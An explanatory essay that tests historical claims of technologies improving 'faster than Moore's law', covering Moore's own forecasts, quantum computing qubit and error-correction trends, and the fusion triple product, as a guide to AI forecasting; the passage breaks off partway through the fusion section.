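# Claims that a new technology is improving faster than Moore's law: how often they held, and what that means for AI forecasts

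## What "faster than Moore's law" means and how to score such a claim

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 41% a year. Chips stayed near that pace for roughly half a century, and the law became the standard example of fast, steady technical progress. People who promote or study other technologies have used it as a yardstick. They have said that quantum computers, DNA sequencing, disk drives, optical networks and AI were each improving "faster than Moore's law", and occasionally that one was improving faster than exponentially.

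These claims bear on forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A forecaster who projects a growth rate forward gets a very different date if the rate fades after three years than if it lasts for twenty, so it matters how often past claims held. Counting them requires first deciding what would make such a claim true, which isn't obvious, partly because people use "Moore's law" to mean three different things.

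### Twelve months, twenty-four months, eighteen months

Gordon Moore was a chemist who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. His original argument was about cost. Putting more components (transistors, resistors, diodes) on one chip spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also raises the odds that a defect ruins the whole chip. So at any given time, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated that this number was 50 and had been doubling roughly every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which meant 65,000 components by 1975. He based this on five points on a chart, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

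A decade later, Moore broke this growth into its sources in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Between 1959 and 1975, chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had increased component density about 32-fold. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but doubling every year required an increase of about 65,000-fold. The remaining factor of about 100 had to come from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", mainly squeezing wasted space out of the layout. He expected this to contribute at most another factor of four. Without it, he thought, the number of components would be doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

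The 18-month version of Moore's law came from Intel's marketing. At an anniversary event transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005), former Intel manager Dave House explained that doubling transistors every two years allowed performance to double about every 18 months, and that performance was what sold microprocessors. People then applied the 18-month figure to transistors. Moore said "I never said 18 months" in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, but this had little effect. In *More on Moore's Law*, Brenner (2001) found a published chart whose line doubled every 26 months, although its caption implied 18.

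A difference of a few months in doubling time compounds over decades. Microprocessor Report (2004) started from a 50-transistor chip in 1965 and projected the transistor count for 2004 under all three versions.

| Version | Doubling time | Growth a year | Growth in ten years | Implied transistors in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's 1965 projection | 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold | 27.4 trillion |
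| House's performance figure | 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 3.3 billion |
| Moore's 1975 revision | 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | 37 million |

Intel's actual processors that year had between 125 million and 592 million transistors. That works out to a doubling every 20 to 22 months, which agrees with Moore's 2005 estimate of about 21.

A technology growing at 50% a year is improving faster than Moore's law if the law means doubling every two years, but slower if it means doubling every 18 months. People who make the comparison rarely say which version they mean, and the version can change even within one document. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power used to train the largest AI systems had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Its original wording, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves, compared this with the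 12-fold growth that an 18-month doubling time would have given. The corrected version uses a two-year doubling time, which gives 7-fold growth. The change hardly matters here because 300,000-fold is so much larger than either figure.

Doubling every two years, or 41% a year, is the sensible bar because it is Moore's own figure and fits the long record best, but it is a convention, and the rate for chips has varied around it. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, found that Intel's microprocessors had a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, plotted the smallest area a transistor can occupy and found that density had doubled every 2.2 years up to 2002, with a marked slowdown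 since 2020. A technology can therefore improve faster than today's chips while falling well short of 41% a year.

### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of G each year doubles every log 2 / log G years. For example, a quantity that grows tenfold each year doubles every 3.6 months.

Continuous growth rates are easy to mistake for annual ones. Mollick (2006), in a history of how Moore's law became established, fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and reported 31% improvement a year, "or a doubling around every 26 months". But by the formula, doubling every 26 months is 38% improvement a year. The two figures agree only if 31% is a continuous rate, like interest that compounds at every instant. Someone who compared that 31% with the usual 41% would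 think memory chips lagged Moore's law by much more than they did.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Doubly exponential growth is an extreme kind of superexponential growth in which the exponent grows exponentially, as in 2^(2^n).

Suppose three quantities all start at 2 and reach 4 after one step. Over the next four steps, the exponential one keeps doubling, to 8, 16, 32 and 64. The superexponential one, in this example, triples at the second step, quadruples at the third, and so on, which gives 12, 48, 240 and 1,440. The doubly exponential one is squared at each step, which gives 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the exponential quantity is a straight line, the superexponential one bends upward, and the doubly exponential one looks like an exponential curve.

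After two steps the three are at 8, 12 and 16, close enough that a generous choice of data points could easily hide the difference. After five steps the largest is 67 million times the smallest. A doubly exponential claim that rests on two or three early measurements therefore has little evidence behind it, but it is unusually easy to check by waiting a few more steps.

### Better, cheaper, or just bigger

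Moore counted components on a chip. Tuomi traced how later writers stretched Moore's law to the processing power of a chip, then to computing power in general, then to the price of computing power. These quantities can grow at different rates. For comparisons with other technologies, the most important distinction is between performance (what one unit can do), performance per dollar, and total scale (how much of the technology someone has put together in one place).

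Total scale differs from the other measures because people can increase it by spending more. Chips improved at a roughly constant price per acre of silicon. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, observed that finished silicon had sold for on the order of a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business, so when transistors per acre doubled, transistors per dollar roughly doubled too. By contrast, *AI and compute* attributes the growth in AI training compute partly to better hardware but mostly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

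If performance per dollar grows at Moore's 41% a year and spending triples every year, total scale grows 4.2-fold a year, which seems to far outpace Moore's law. Once spending levels off, growth drops back to 41%. Spending has to level off at some point. OpenAI estimated that the hardware behind the largest training runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars, and that the world's yearly hardware budget was a trillion. Starting from $5 million, spending that triples every year would reach $1 trillion in about eleven years. That is a long time, and growth that comes from spending can produce results as real as any other growth. But the budget limits this growth, so a forecaster has to consider the budget separately.

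Experience curves complicate claims about cost. Under an experience curve, also called Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The decline depends on the number of units made rather than on time, so costs fall quickly only while producers keep doubling their total output.

### Three tests

A claim of this kind has a metric, the quantity that is supposed to be growing, and usually an outcome, the practical result that the growth is supposed to bring. With Rose's law in quantum computing, for instance, the metric is the number of qubits (a quantum computer's basic units) on a chip and the outcome is a useful quantum computer. Three questions settle how the claim fared:

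1. Was it true of its metric when the speaker made it?
2. Did the rate last for the period claimed or, if the speaker named none, for as long again as the record behind the claim?
3. Did the outcome arrive by the date implied?

The default period in the question about duration is lenient, because a claim based on four years of data has to hold for only four more. A failure is therefore informative, but passing on a short record is only weak evidence for the claim.

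Moore's own forecasts are a good first test because they are the most famous success of this kind. The chart of Fairchild's devices supports his 1965 claim of yearly doubling. It rises from one transistor in 1959 to about sixty components in 1965, which is very nearly a doubling every year, though the last device was still in the laboratory. But Moore's article also included cost curves, and in Tuomi's reading these put the cheapest design at about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, a doubling every 15 or 16 months. Strictly, the slower rate is the relevant one, because the metric Moore named was the cheapest design.

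Moore later counted nine of the ten doublings he had predicted for 1965 to 1975. Tuomi disputes that the rate held. The 1975 chip that Moore used to close the series was a new type of memory with 16,384 bits, plotted at about 32,000 components, and Intel stopped making it within months. Intel's general-purpose 8080 processor of about the same time had 4,500 transistors, only some six doublings up from 1965. Mollick adds that Moore's chart has no chips between 1965 and 1968, because Moore left out products that fell well short of what was technically possible. The forecast was about the cheapest chips, but the metric had since shifted to the most complex ones, and hardly anyone noticed. The rate probably held, narrowly, for the most complex chips anyone could make, but nobody has shown that it held for the cheapest.

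In his 1965 article, Moore predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. All of them came, but he gave no dates for them, so their timing can't be scored.

Moore's 1975 revision shows that a claim can get the rate right but the timing wrong. Moore expected yearly doubling to continue for about five more years before slowing to every two years, because he knew Intel was developing denser memory chips. Those chips proved too sensitive to stray radiation, and the slowdown came at once. As Mollick points out, the new rate was correct but the predicted number of components was still too high. Assuming five years of yearly doubling instead of doubling every two years overestimates the number of components by a factor of up to 5.7, which takes five years to make up at the slower rate. A product that needed a given number of components could therefore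 have arrived five years later than forecast, even though the forecast had exactly the right doubling time.

A claim can also fail because the rate, though real, rests on a one-time gain, as with the "cleverness" factor, or because a trend is extended too far. Moore remarked in 1975 that silicon wafers had been growing about as fast as the chips cut from them and could be expected to continue. A colleague later worked out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000, but the industry was using 12-inch wafers in 2005. A metric can also keep growing after it stops tracking the benefit people expect from it. Jones explains that smaller transistors were also faster until the mid-2000s, when heat prevented further gains in speed from shrinking them. Transistor counts kept rising, but forecasts of ever-higher clock speeds based on those counts failed. Conversely, a predicted outcome can arrive even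 if the predicted rate doesn't last. Home computers arrived although the yearly doubling behind the original forecast did not survive the 1970s, because they needed less growth than the forecast assumed.

A claim can be scored only if it has a metric to measure and a rate or date that a measurement could contradict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made one claim that can be scored and one that cannot in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay. One observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, compared with "2x every 18 months" for Moore's law. It has a metric and a rate, and its example runs from early 2023 to mid-2024, so the rate ought to last at least another year and a half or so. The next is that the socioeconomic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is "super-exponential in nature". Altman gives no unit for intelligence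 or value, and the claim does not involve time.

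## Quantum computers: qubit counts, Neven's law and quantum volume

Three claims about quantum computing are specific enough to test. In the early 2000s Geordie Rose, the founder of the Canadian company D-Wave, suggested that the number of qubits in its machines should double every year. In 2019 Hartmut Neven, the head of Google's quantum computing lab, said that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at a doubly exponential rate. In 2020 Honeywell's quantum division promised to improve its machines tenfold every year for five years. All three rates are far above the 41% a year of Moore's law. The division's successor kept the promise, but its machines still fall short of what the best-studied useful problems require by a factor of about 100,000.

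### Qubits, errors and two kinds of machine

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can also be in a combination of the two, and describing n qubits completely takes 2^n numbers, one for each possible string of n bits. Four qubits take 16 numbers and 50 take about a quadrillion, which is why ordinary ("classical") computers struggle to simulate quantum ones. But a measurement returns only one string of n bits, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer at once and read off the best. A quantum algorithm has to make the numbers attached to wrong answers cancel out. Researchers know how to do this for some kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, but for most problems a quantum computer offers no speed-up.

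Engineers make qubits from superconducting circuits, from ions (charged atoms) in electric fields, from neutral atoms in laser beams, and in several other ways. No one yet knows which technology will win (Quanta Magazine, *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time*, 2026). Errors are the main difficulty in all of them. A computation is a sequence of gates, which are operations on one or two qubits, and the two-qubit gates fail most often. In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) estimated that the best machines then could apply about 1,000 gates before an error became likely. It takes hundreds of millions of gates to factor a 2,048-bit number and so break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard.

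Error correction, the proposed solution, spreads the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checks which of them have failed, without disturbing the stored information. The extra qubits can fail too, so the method helps only if the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th, which is about 1% for the surface code, the usual choice for superconducting machines. Below the threshold, the logical error rate is proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where the code distance d measures the redundancy. Raising d by two therefore cuts the logical error rate tenfold if p is a tenth of the threshold, but only halves it if p is half the threshold. The number of physical qubits grows roughly as d squared, so a machine well below the threshold gets exponentially fewer errors for a moderate number of extra qubits. A computer that can control errors this way throughout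 a computation is called fault tolerant.

All of this applies to gate-based machines. D-Wave became known for a different kind, an analog device called a quantum annealer. The user sets the couplings between qubits so that their lowest-energy arrangement represents the answer to an optimization problem, and the machine settles towards that arrangement. Sevilla and Riedel leave annealers out of their forecast because annealers have no practical error correction scheme for long computations. Annealer qubit counts therefore can't be compared with gate-based ones.

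### Rose's law

D-Wave had one working qubit in 2003. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who invested in the company that year and sat on its board, coined the name "Rose's law" for Rose's suggestion that the number of qubits would double every year. Doubling yearly from one qubit in 2003 would give 131,072 by 2020. D-Wave's 2020 machine had just over 5,000, about 4% of that.

D-Wave's qubit count grew 5,000-fold in 17 years, or 65% a year, which beat Moore's law over the whole period. But most of the lead came early. Jurvetson found in his own 2020 review that the count had doubled every year for the first decade and, since then, about every two years, the same pace as Moore's law. Working back from 5,000 at the slower pace gives about 440 qubits in 2013. Doubling every year would have given 1,024, so even the first decade fell somewhat short of that rate. Jurvetson added that nothing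 in particular marked 2013 as a turning point, and that a single line through all 17 years would show a doubling time of roughly 18 months.

The default test of duration is whether a rate lasts as long again as the record behind it. This test means little for Rose's original claim, because he had almost no record to extrapolate from. It means more for the version Jurvetson publicized in 2012, which had nine years of data behind it. Yearly doubling had to continue until 2021 to pass, but it slowed almost immediately.

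Jurvetson also drew a much bolder conclusion from the trend by assuming that a quantum computer's power grows exponentially with its number of qubits. If each added qubit doubles the power, going from 500 to 1,000 qubits multiplies it by 2^500, a number with 151 digits. On this basis he described a very near future in which D-Wave's machines would overtake conventional computers, outperform all the computers on Earth combined a year later, and a year after that solve problems beyond any conventional computer, even one made from the entire universe. He asked readers to suspend disbelief and concluded only that this was "not impossible". He also recognized that the main risk lay in the link between the number of qubits and performance.

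Rose's law roughly held for qubit counts for about ten years, but the outcome Jurvetson attached to it, outperforming every computer on Earth, did not arrive on anything like his schedule. In December 2015 he celebrated a Google result in which a D-Wave machine was 100 million times faster than a classical method on a test problem, which is far short of that outcome. In 2020 Sevilla and Riedel still classed annealers as prototypes, a stage below machines that can solve a problem no classical computer feasibly could.

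### Neven's law

Neven's claim has the same structure as Jurvetson's argument but concerns gate-based machines. Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing’s Rise?* explains that the claimed growth is doubly exponential, meaning that one exponential is in the exponent of another. Simulating a quantum computer on a classical one takes exponentially more computation with each added qubit, and Neven said that Google's best chips were themselves improving exponentially, because lower error rates allowed engineers to build larger processors. If the number of usable qubits goes from 4 to 8 to 16, for example, the description that a classical computer has to keep track of goes from 16 numbers to 256 to 65,536, squaring at each step.

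Neven's law describes doubly exponential growth in the computation a classical computer needs to simulate a quantum computer. The number of usable qubits grows only exponentially, and the size of the problems the quantum computer can handle may also grow only exponentially.

The published evidence for Neven's law covered about three months. In December 2018 a laptop could reproduce a calculation from Google's best chip. In January an improved chip required a powerful desktop computer, and by February Google's researchers were running jobs on a million processors. These results don't establish the shape of the growth curve. If the chip had gained ten usable qubits in January and ten more in February, which is linear growth, the computation needed to simulate it would have risen about a thousandfold each time.

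Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist quoted in the Quanta article, made a similar objection in *Quanta of Solace*. He denied endorsing the law and was reluctant to fit any curve to a set of numbers that "so far hasn't exceeded about 50". He did think that progress up to then had shifted the burden of proof to people who believe large quantum computers are impossible. Andrew Childs, who co-directed a quantum computing center at the University of Maryland, doubted the law because classical chips and algorithms keep improving too, so he found it hard to say that the gain was doubly exponential.

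Later data on both points favor the doubters. Google's Willow chip, among the most advanced processors in a 2026 comparison, has 105 qubits, about one doubling since Aaronson wrote. *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (Le Régent, 2025) found that, across all laboratories, the largest superconducting machines had doubled their qubits every 2.6 years and halved their two-qubit errors in about the same time, though error rates had recently improved more slowly. If qubit counts kept doubling every 2.6 years, the computation needed to simulate the machines would still grow doubly exponentially, at least in theory, but it would not produce the month-to-month change that inspired Neven's law.

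Classical simulation methods also improve, and they do so in jumps. In July 2026 IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a quantum computation beyond the reach of leading classical methods. The first version ran on a line of qubits with open ends, and other researchers exploited that layout to simulate it in about 159 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or one hour on 159 of them. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that joins the qubits into a ring, which rules out that shortcut. It has 64 qubits and 314 T gates, the gates that make such circuits hard to simulate. The team found no existing classical method that could handle it, but leaves open that better algorithms might. The factor of two per qubit in Neven's law is therefore an upper limit on the classical computation needed, and someone who finds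 structure in a circuit can get by with far less.

Neven said of quantum supremacy, meaning a calculation that no classical computer can feasibly match, "we think we will achieve it in 2019". Google announced it that year. Sevilla and Riedel describe a chip that took 0.02 seconds to draw samples that would take the fastest supercomputer two and a half days. That's a large gap, though two and a half days is hardly infeasible, and the samples had no use. Neven's prediction came true on a narrow reading, but a few months of data can't settle whether the growth was ever doubly exponential, as Neven's law claims.

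### Tenfold a year in quantum volume

IBM introduced quantum volume as a single score for a gate-based machine. The test runs random circuits with n qubits and n layers of gates. A machine passes if it produces the more probable outputs more than two-thirds of the time, which gives it a quantum volume of 2^n. Quantinuum (2022) reported a pass at n = 12, using 200 circuits and running each 100 times. The machine produced the more probable outputs 69.04% of the time and scored 2^12, or 4,096, the highest score possible with its 12 qubits.

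Honeywell made its promise of tenfold growth in March 2020. Its quantum division merged with Cambridge Quantum in late 2021 to form Quantinuum, and in May 2025 Quantinuum (2025) announced a quantum volume of 2^23, or 8,388,608. The starting point in 2020 was 2^6, or 64. The score had therefore risen 131,072-fold, against the 100,000-fold that the promise required. (By coincidence, 131,072 is also the number of qubits that Rose's law predicted for 2020.)

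Since the score is 2^n, each doubling means that the machine can use one more qubit and run one more layer of gates. Seventeen doublings in five years come to 3.4 more usable qubits a year. The same progress looks very different depending on what one counts:

| Measure | 2020 | 2025 | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum volume | 64 | 8,388,608 | 131,072-fold | 3.5 months |
| Size of circuit (qubits × layers) | 36 | 529 | 14.7-fold | 15.5 months |
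| Usable qubits | 6 | 23 | 3.8-fold | 31 months |

Quantinuum's usable qubit count grew more slowly than Moore's law, but the size of circuit its machines could run grew faster, at 71% a year. The promised tenfold annual growth in quantum volume amounts to adding a fixed number of usable qubits each year, because quantum volume tracks the computation needed to simulate the qubits classically, which grows exponentially with their number. Neven's law uses the same measure, so it turns exponential growth in qubits into doubly exponential growth.

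Quantinuum's promise was still meaningful, because adding usable qubits is hard. A larger circuit contains more gates, and all of them have to work well enough for the whole circuit to pass. Quantinuum named a metric, a rate and a period in advance and met all three, which was not true of either of the other claims. But it did not promise any practical result by a given date. It quoted IBM's view that a higher quantum volume means more potential for solving real-world problems, which doesn't specify how much potential a score of 8 million represents.

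### How far the machines are from useful problems

Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) try to measure that distance in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*. The team, which includes Quantinuum staff, considers quantum volume only loosely connected to the demands of useful problems. Quantum volume also becomes impossible to check as machines grow, because checking it requires simulating the test circuits on a classical computer. The team's replacement, QUOPS, is roughly the number of operations in the largest random circuit that a machine can run successfully. Two-qubit gates count double, and circuits that are too narrow or too shallow don't qualify.

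| Machine | Physical qubits | QUOPS score | Circuit width at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 | 6 |
| IBM Boston | 156 | 204 | 6 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | 56 | 1,320 | 12 |
| Quantinuum Helios-1 | 98 | 1,504 | 16 |

The machine with the most qubits has the lowest score. Google's and IBM's qubits sit on a flat chip and interact only with their neighbors, so a gate between distant qubits takes many steps. Quantinuum moves its ions so that any two can interact, but this makes the machine slow. Quantinuum's Helios runs about 300 two-qubit operations a second, while Google's Willow runs 20 million. All four machines achieved their scores on circuits that a laptop could easily simulate, because describing 16 qubits takes only 65,536 numbers.

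Breaking RSA-2048 would take a score of about 250 million. Computing an energy level of FeMoco, a molecule chemists often use as a test case, would take about 340 million. The best machines are five orders of magnitude short of both. Repeating a computation up to 10,000 times and correcting the results statistically raises Helios's score to about 20,000, but that is still four orders of magnitude short, and it makes the machine about a thousand times slower.

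Proctor and colleagues also used quantum volume results going back to 2018 to estimate what earlier machines would have scored. Quantinuum's score has doubled about every 1.4 years and IBM's about every 2.1 years. Over five years, Quantinuum's rate gives a 12-fold increase. This is close to the 14.7-fold increase in circuit size above, as expected, because both come from the same kind of data. IBM's score has grown 39% a year, almost exactly the rate of Moore's law.

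Getting from 1,504 to 250 million takes a little over 17 doublings. Quantinuum's quantum volume doubled 17 times in five years, but at 1.4 years per doubling, the increase to 250 million would take 24 years, until 2050. The same calculation for IBM gives about 2069. The team therefore estimates a range of 2050 to 2070 for useful problems if the trend continues.

The team doesn't expect the historical trend to continue. Without error correction, a machine whose operations fail with probability ε can score at most about 1/(2ε), or 500 when one operation in 1,000 fails, no matter how many qubits it has. Progress would then level off long before 2050. With error correction, progress could be much faster than the trend. The team modeled a flat chip with 5,000 to 50,000 qubits and an error rate of one in 1,000, which would score about 330 without error correction and could reach 270,000 with it.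 A machine with up to 10,000 fully connected qubits and better gates would score about 10,000 without error correction and could reach 2.2 million with it. Even that is more than 100 times too low to break RSA-2048. Some companies and agencies promise scientifically transformative machines in the early 2030s, which the team calculates would require progress four times as fast as the historical trend.

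### Logical qubits in late 2026

So far, error correction mostly reduces performance more than it improves it. On Helios, Proctor and colleagues measured a benchmark score of 40 for error-corrected logical qubits, compared with 1,504 for the bare physical qubits. They had chosen a simple code, and improvements to the method had already raised the score from 24. But the case for a coming acceleration rests on how quickly logical errors fall as redundancy increases, and the autumn 2026 results on this are strong.

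Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored a logical qubit in Helios at three levels of redundancy and counted how often the stored information went wrong in each cycle of checks:

| Code distance | Physical qubits used | Logical errors per million cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 5 |

Each step cut errors about 12-fold. The distance-7 figure rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 9 per million cycles. If errors kept falling 12-fold for six more steps, a logical qubit made of 541 physical ones would fail about twice in a trillion cycles. That is about the error rate needed to factor RSA-2048, which takes about 1,400 logical qubits and 700 million of the most demanding gates, or roughly a trillion opportunities for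 error. Storage alone would take about 760,000 physical qubits.

Helios, a trapped-ion computer, has 98 physical qubits. Le Régent found that the largest trapped-ion machines had doubled their qubit counts only every five years. At that rate, going from 98 to 760,000 would take about 65 years. The quality of logical qubits now looks like a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2020, and the number of physical qubits is the bigger one, at least for trapped ions. Building a 760,000-qubit trapped-ion machine in the 2030s would require a design that scales far faster than past ones.

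Storage is also easier than computation. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2.8 errors per 10,000 two-qubit logical gates on Helios, with two logical qubits packed into one block. Lavasani and colleagues reduced this to about 0.7 per 10,000 with a more redundant code. These tests used only Clifford gates, a limited set that a classical computer can simulate efficiently. Lavasani's team also decoded the checks after the experiment, though some of their decoders were fast enough to keep up with the machine. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports that Quantinuum has since decoded errors while a computation was running, and with a full set of gates.

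Superconducting machines are at an earlier stage on this measure. *Teleportation of Logical Qubits using Lattice Surgery with Superconducting Circuits*, a November 2026 paper from a team that includes researchers at ETH Zurich, describes transferring a state between two logical qubits on a circuit of 41 physical qubits. The experiment used distance 3, the lowest level in the table above.

The IBM and Chicago experiment reduced effective gate errors tenfold on 64 encoded qubits, but it did so by detecting errors rather than correcting them. The computer discarded every run that failed a check, and only about one in 2,600 survived. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't scale indefinitely, because larger circuits leave fewer runs to keep.

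### Scoring a cautious forecast

In 2020 Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated record qubit counts and error rates for superconducting machines. They put the chance of proof-of-concept fault tolerance before 2026 at less than 5%, with a median date of early 2030. They put the chance of a quantum computer breaking RSA-2048 before 2039 at less than 5%, with a median of about 2050. They considered these forecasts optimistic, because they assumed that exponential progress would continue and that a single machine could combine the record count with the record error rate. Many experts were even more optimistic. In an earlier survey that Sevilla and Riedel cite, half of the respondents thought it likely or highly likely that quantum computers could break RSA-2048 by 2035.

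To score the forecast by its own definition, one has to calculate what they call generalized logical qubits. This is the number of physical qubits multiplied by

f = [4 · log(√10 · p / p_L) / log(p_th / p) + 1]^(−2)

where p is the two-qubit error rate, p_th is the 1% threshold, and p_L is the acceptable logical error rate, which they set at 10^(−18). Proof-of-concept fault tolerance means more than one generalized logical qubit. With an error rate of 0.1%, the fraction of logarithms equals 15.5, so f is 1/63², and one generalized logical qubit takes 3,969 physical ones. Martiel and colleagues found that an error rate of about 0.18% matched the behavior of IBM Boston. With its 156 qubits, that gives about 0.02 generalized logical qubits. Superconducting machines did not come close to the threshold before 2026, and the forecast was right.

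A looser definition would have given an earlier date. The US Department of Energy's *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026) counts several tiny computations from 2024 and 2025 as the first end-to-end fault-tolerant ones, using criteria the physicist Daniel Gottesman proposed about a decade ago. Proctor and colleagues would regard Gottesman's criterion as clearly met only when an error-corrected machine beats every uncorrected one on their benchmark, which hasn't happened yet. The forecast's success is also only modest evidence for its method. An event with a stated chance below 5% did not occur, and a logical error rate of 10^(−18) is so strict that almost any cautious forecaster would have been right too. The forecast date for breaking RSA-2048 is the more serious test, and that date may turn out to be too late, for a reason that has little to do with hardware.

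### The target moves too

Sevilla and Riedel assumed that breaking RSA-2048 takes about 4,100 generalized logical qubits, which at an error rate of 0.1% means 16 million physical ones. This was close to the leading estimate at the time, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå's 2019 figure of 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the number to under a million, running for about five days. By Sevilla and Riedel's formula, a million physical qubits at that error rate are about 250 generalized logical qubits, so the threshold in their forecast had fallen 16-fold. At Le Régent's rate, superconducting qubit counts take about ten years to grow that much.

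A fall from 20 million to one million in six years is a halving every 1.4 years, so better algorithms lowered the target about as fast as Quantinuum's machines were improving. But much of the saving came from running the computation for longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours are 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for five days are 120 million, so the total work fell by only a quarter. Algorithms have improved further since. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) gives 2.66 days for a million qubits, or 16.2 hours for 3.18 million, which is about a third of the qubit-hours needed in 2019. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes how language models helped to find circuits with fewer of the resource-intensive gates. The number of qubits probably matters more than the total work in determining when someone first breaks RSA-2048,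 because building a million qubits is harder than running them for a few more days.

Some estimates are far lower. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) puts the requirement at under 100,000 qubits running for a month, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) puts it at about 23,000 running for 3.14 days. Both rely on hardware that is harder to build. The Pinnacle design connects each qubit to ten others, including distant ones. The other uses "cat" qubits, a superconducting type that suppresses one of the two basic kinds of error, and its estimate assumes that this kind never occurs. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) leaves such estimates out of its chart of progress for this reason, and argues that a larger machine with simple connections may well be easier to make than a smaller one with demanding connections. On comparable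 hardware, the requirement has fallen about 20-fold since 2019, whereas the lowest estimates suggest a fall of several hundred-fold.

Qubit counts have grown fastest in neutral-atom computers. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (Menssen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they had doubled about every 14 months, while gate errors had fallen by about 40% a year. Le Régent found slower rates, with qubit counts doubling about every 17 months and errors halving every 2.3 years, and reported a record of 6,100 qubits. In both estimates, qubit counts grew faster than Moore's law, but both come from people in the field who fitted curves only to the best results.

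Menssen and colleagues think that neutral atoms could reach useful computation within a decade if these rates last, and that this would require arrays of 100,000 to a million qubits. If arrays grow 1.8-fold a year, it would take nearly nine years to get from 6,100 qubits to a million. They also expect gate errors to fall more slowly, either because of physical limits or because engineers have less reason to reduce errors that are already well below the threshold. The trends in size and error also mostly describe different machines. The largest arrays don't usually have the best gates, and some can perform only part of what a quantum computer has to do.

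## Fusion: the triple product and the missing power plant

Fusion researchers based a more modest claim on about thirty years of measurements, compared with about three months for Neven's law. They claimed that their main measure of progress, the triple product, had doubled every 1.8 years, a little faster than the number of transistors on a chip. The long-run average was right, but the triple product had already stopped growing when the comparison was published. It was then about a sixth of what a power plant needs, and growth has not resumed.

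### Density, temperature and confinement time

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mix of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse at a useful rate only at around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. Contact with a solid wall would cool the plasma, so most experiments confine it with magnetic fields. The most successful design so far is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists developed in the 1950s and 1960s.

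The triple product is nTτ, where n is the density of the nuclei, T is their temperature, and τ is the energy confinement time, roughly how long the plasma takes to cool once the heating is off. Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 11.6 million °C.

The target for the triple product goes back to John Lawson, an engineer in Britain's secret fusion program of the 1950s. Lawson was reacting to "the unrealistic expectations of his enthusiastic physics fellows", according to Pitts, Buttery and Pinches, in *Fusion*. The method is to compare heating with losses. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which stays and heats the plasma. In every cubic meter the helium supplies a power of n²⟨σv⟩ε/4, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at a given temperature and ε is the energy of one helium nucleus. The plasma contains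 3nT of heat and loses it over a time τ. If one ignores losses by radiation, it keeps itself hot when

nτ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩ε)

This is the Lawson criterion for ignition, the point at which the plasma needs no outside heating. Multiplying both sides by T puts the triple product on the left. Between about 10 and 20 keV, the reaction rate rises roughly with the square of the temperature, so the right-hand side barely changes and a single number can serve as the target. *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* (Wurzel 2019) puts the target for a power plant at about 50 × 10^20 keV·s/m³.

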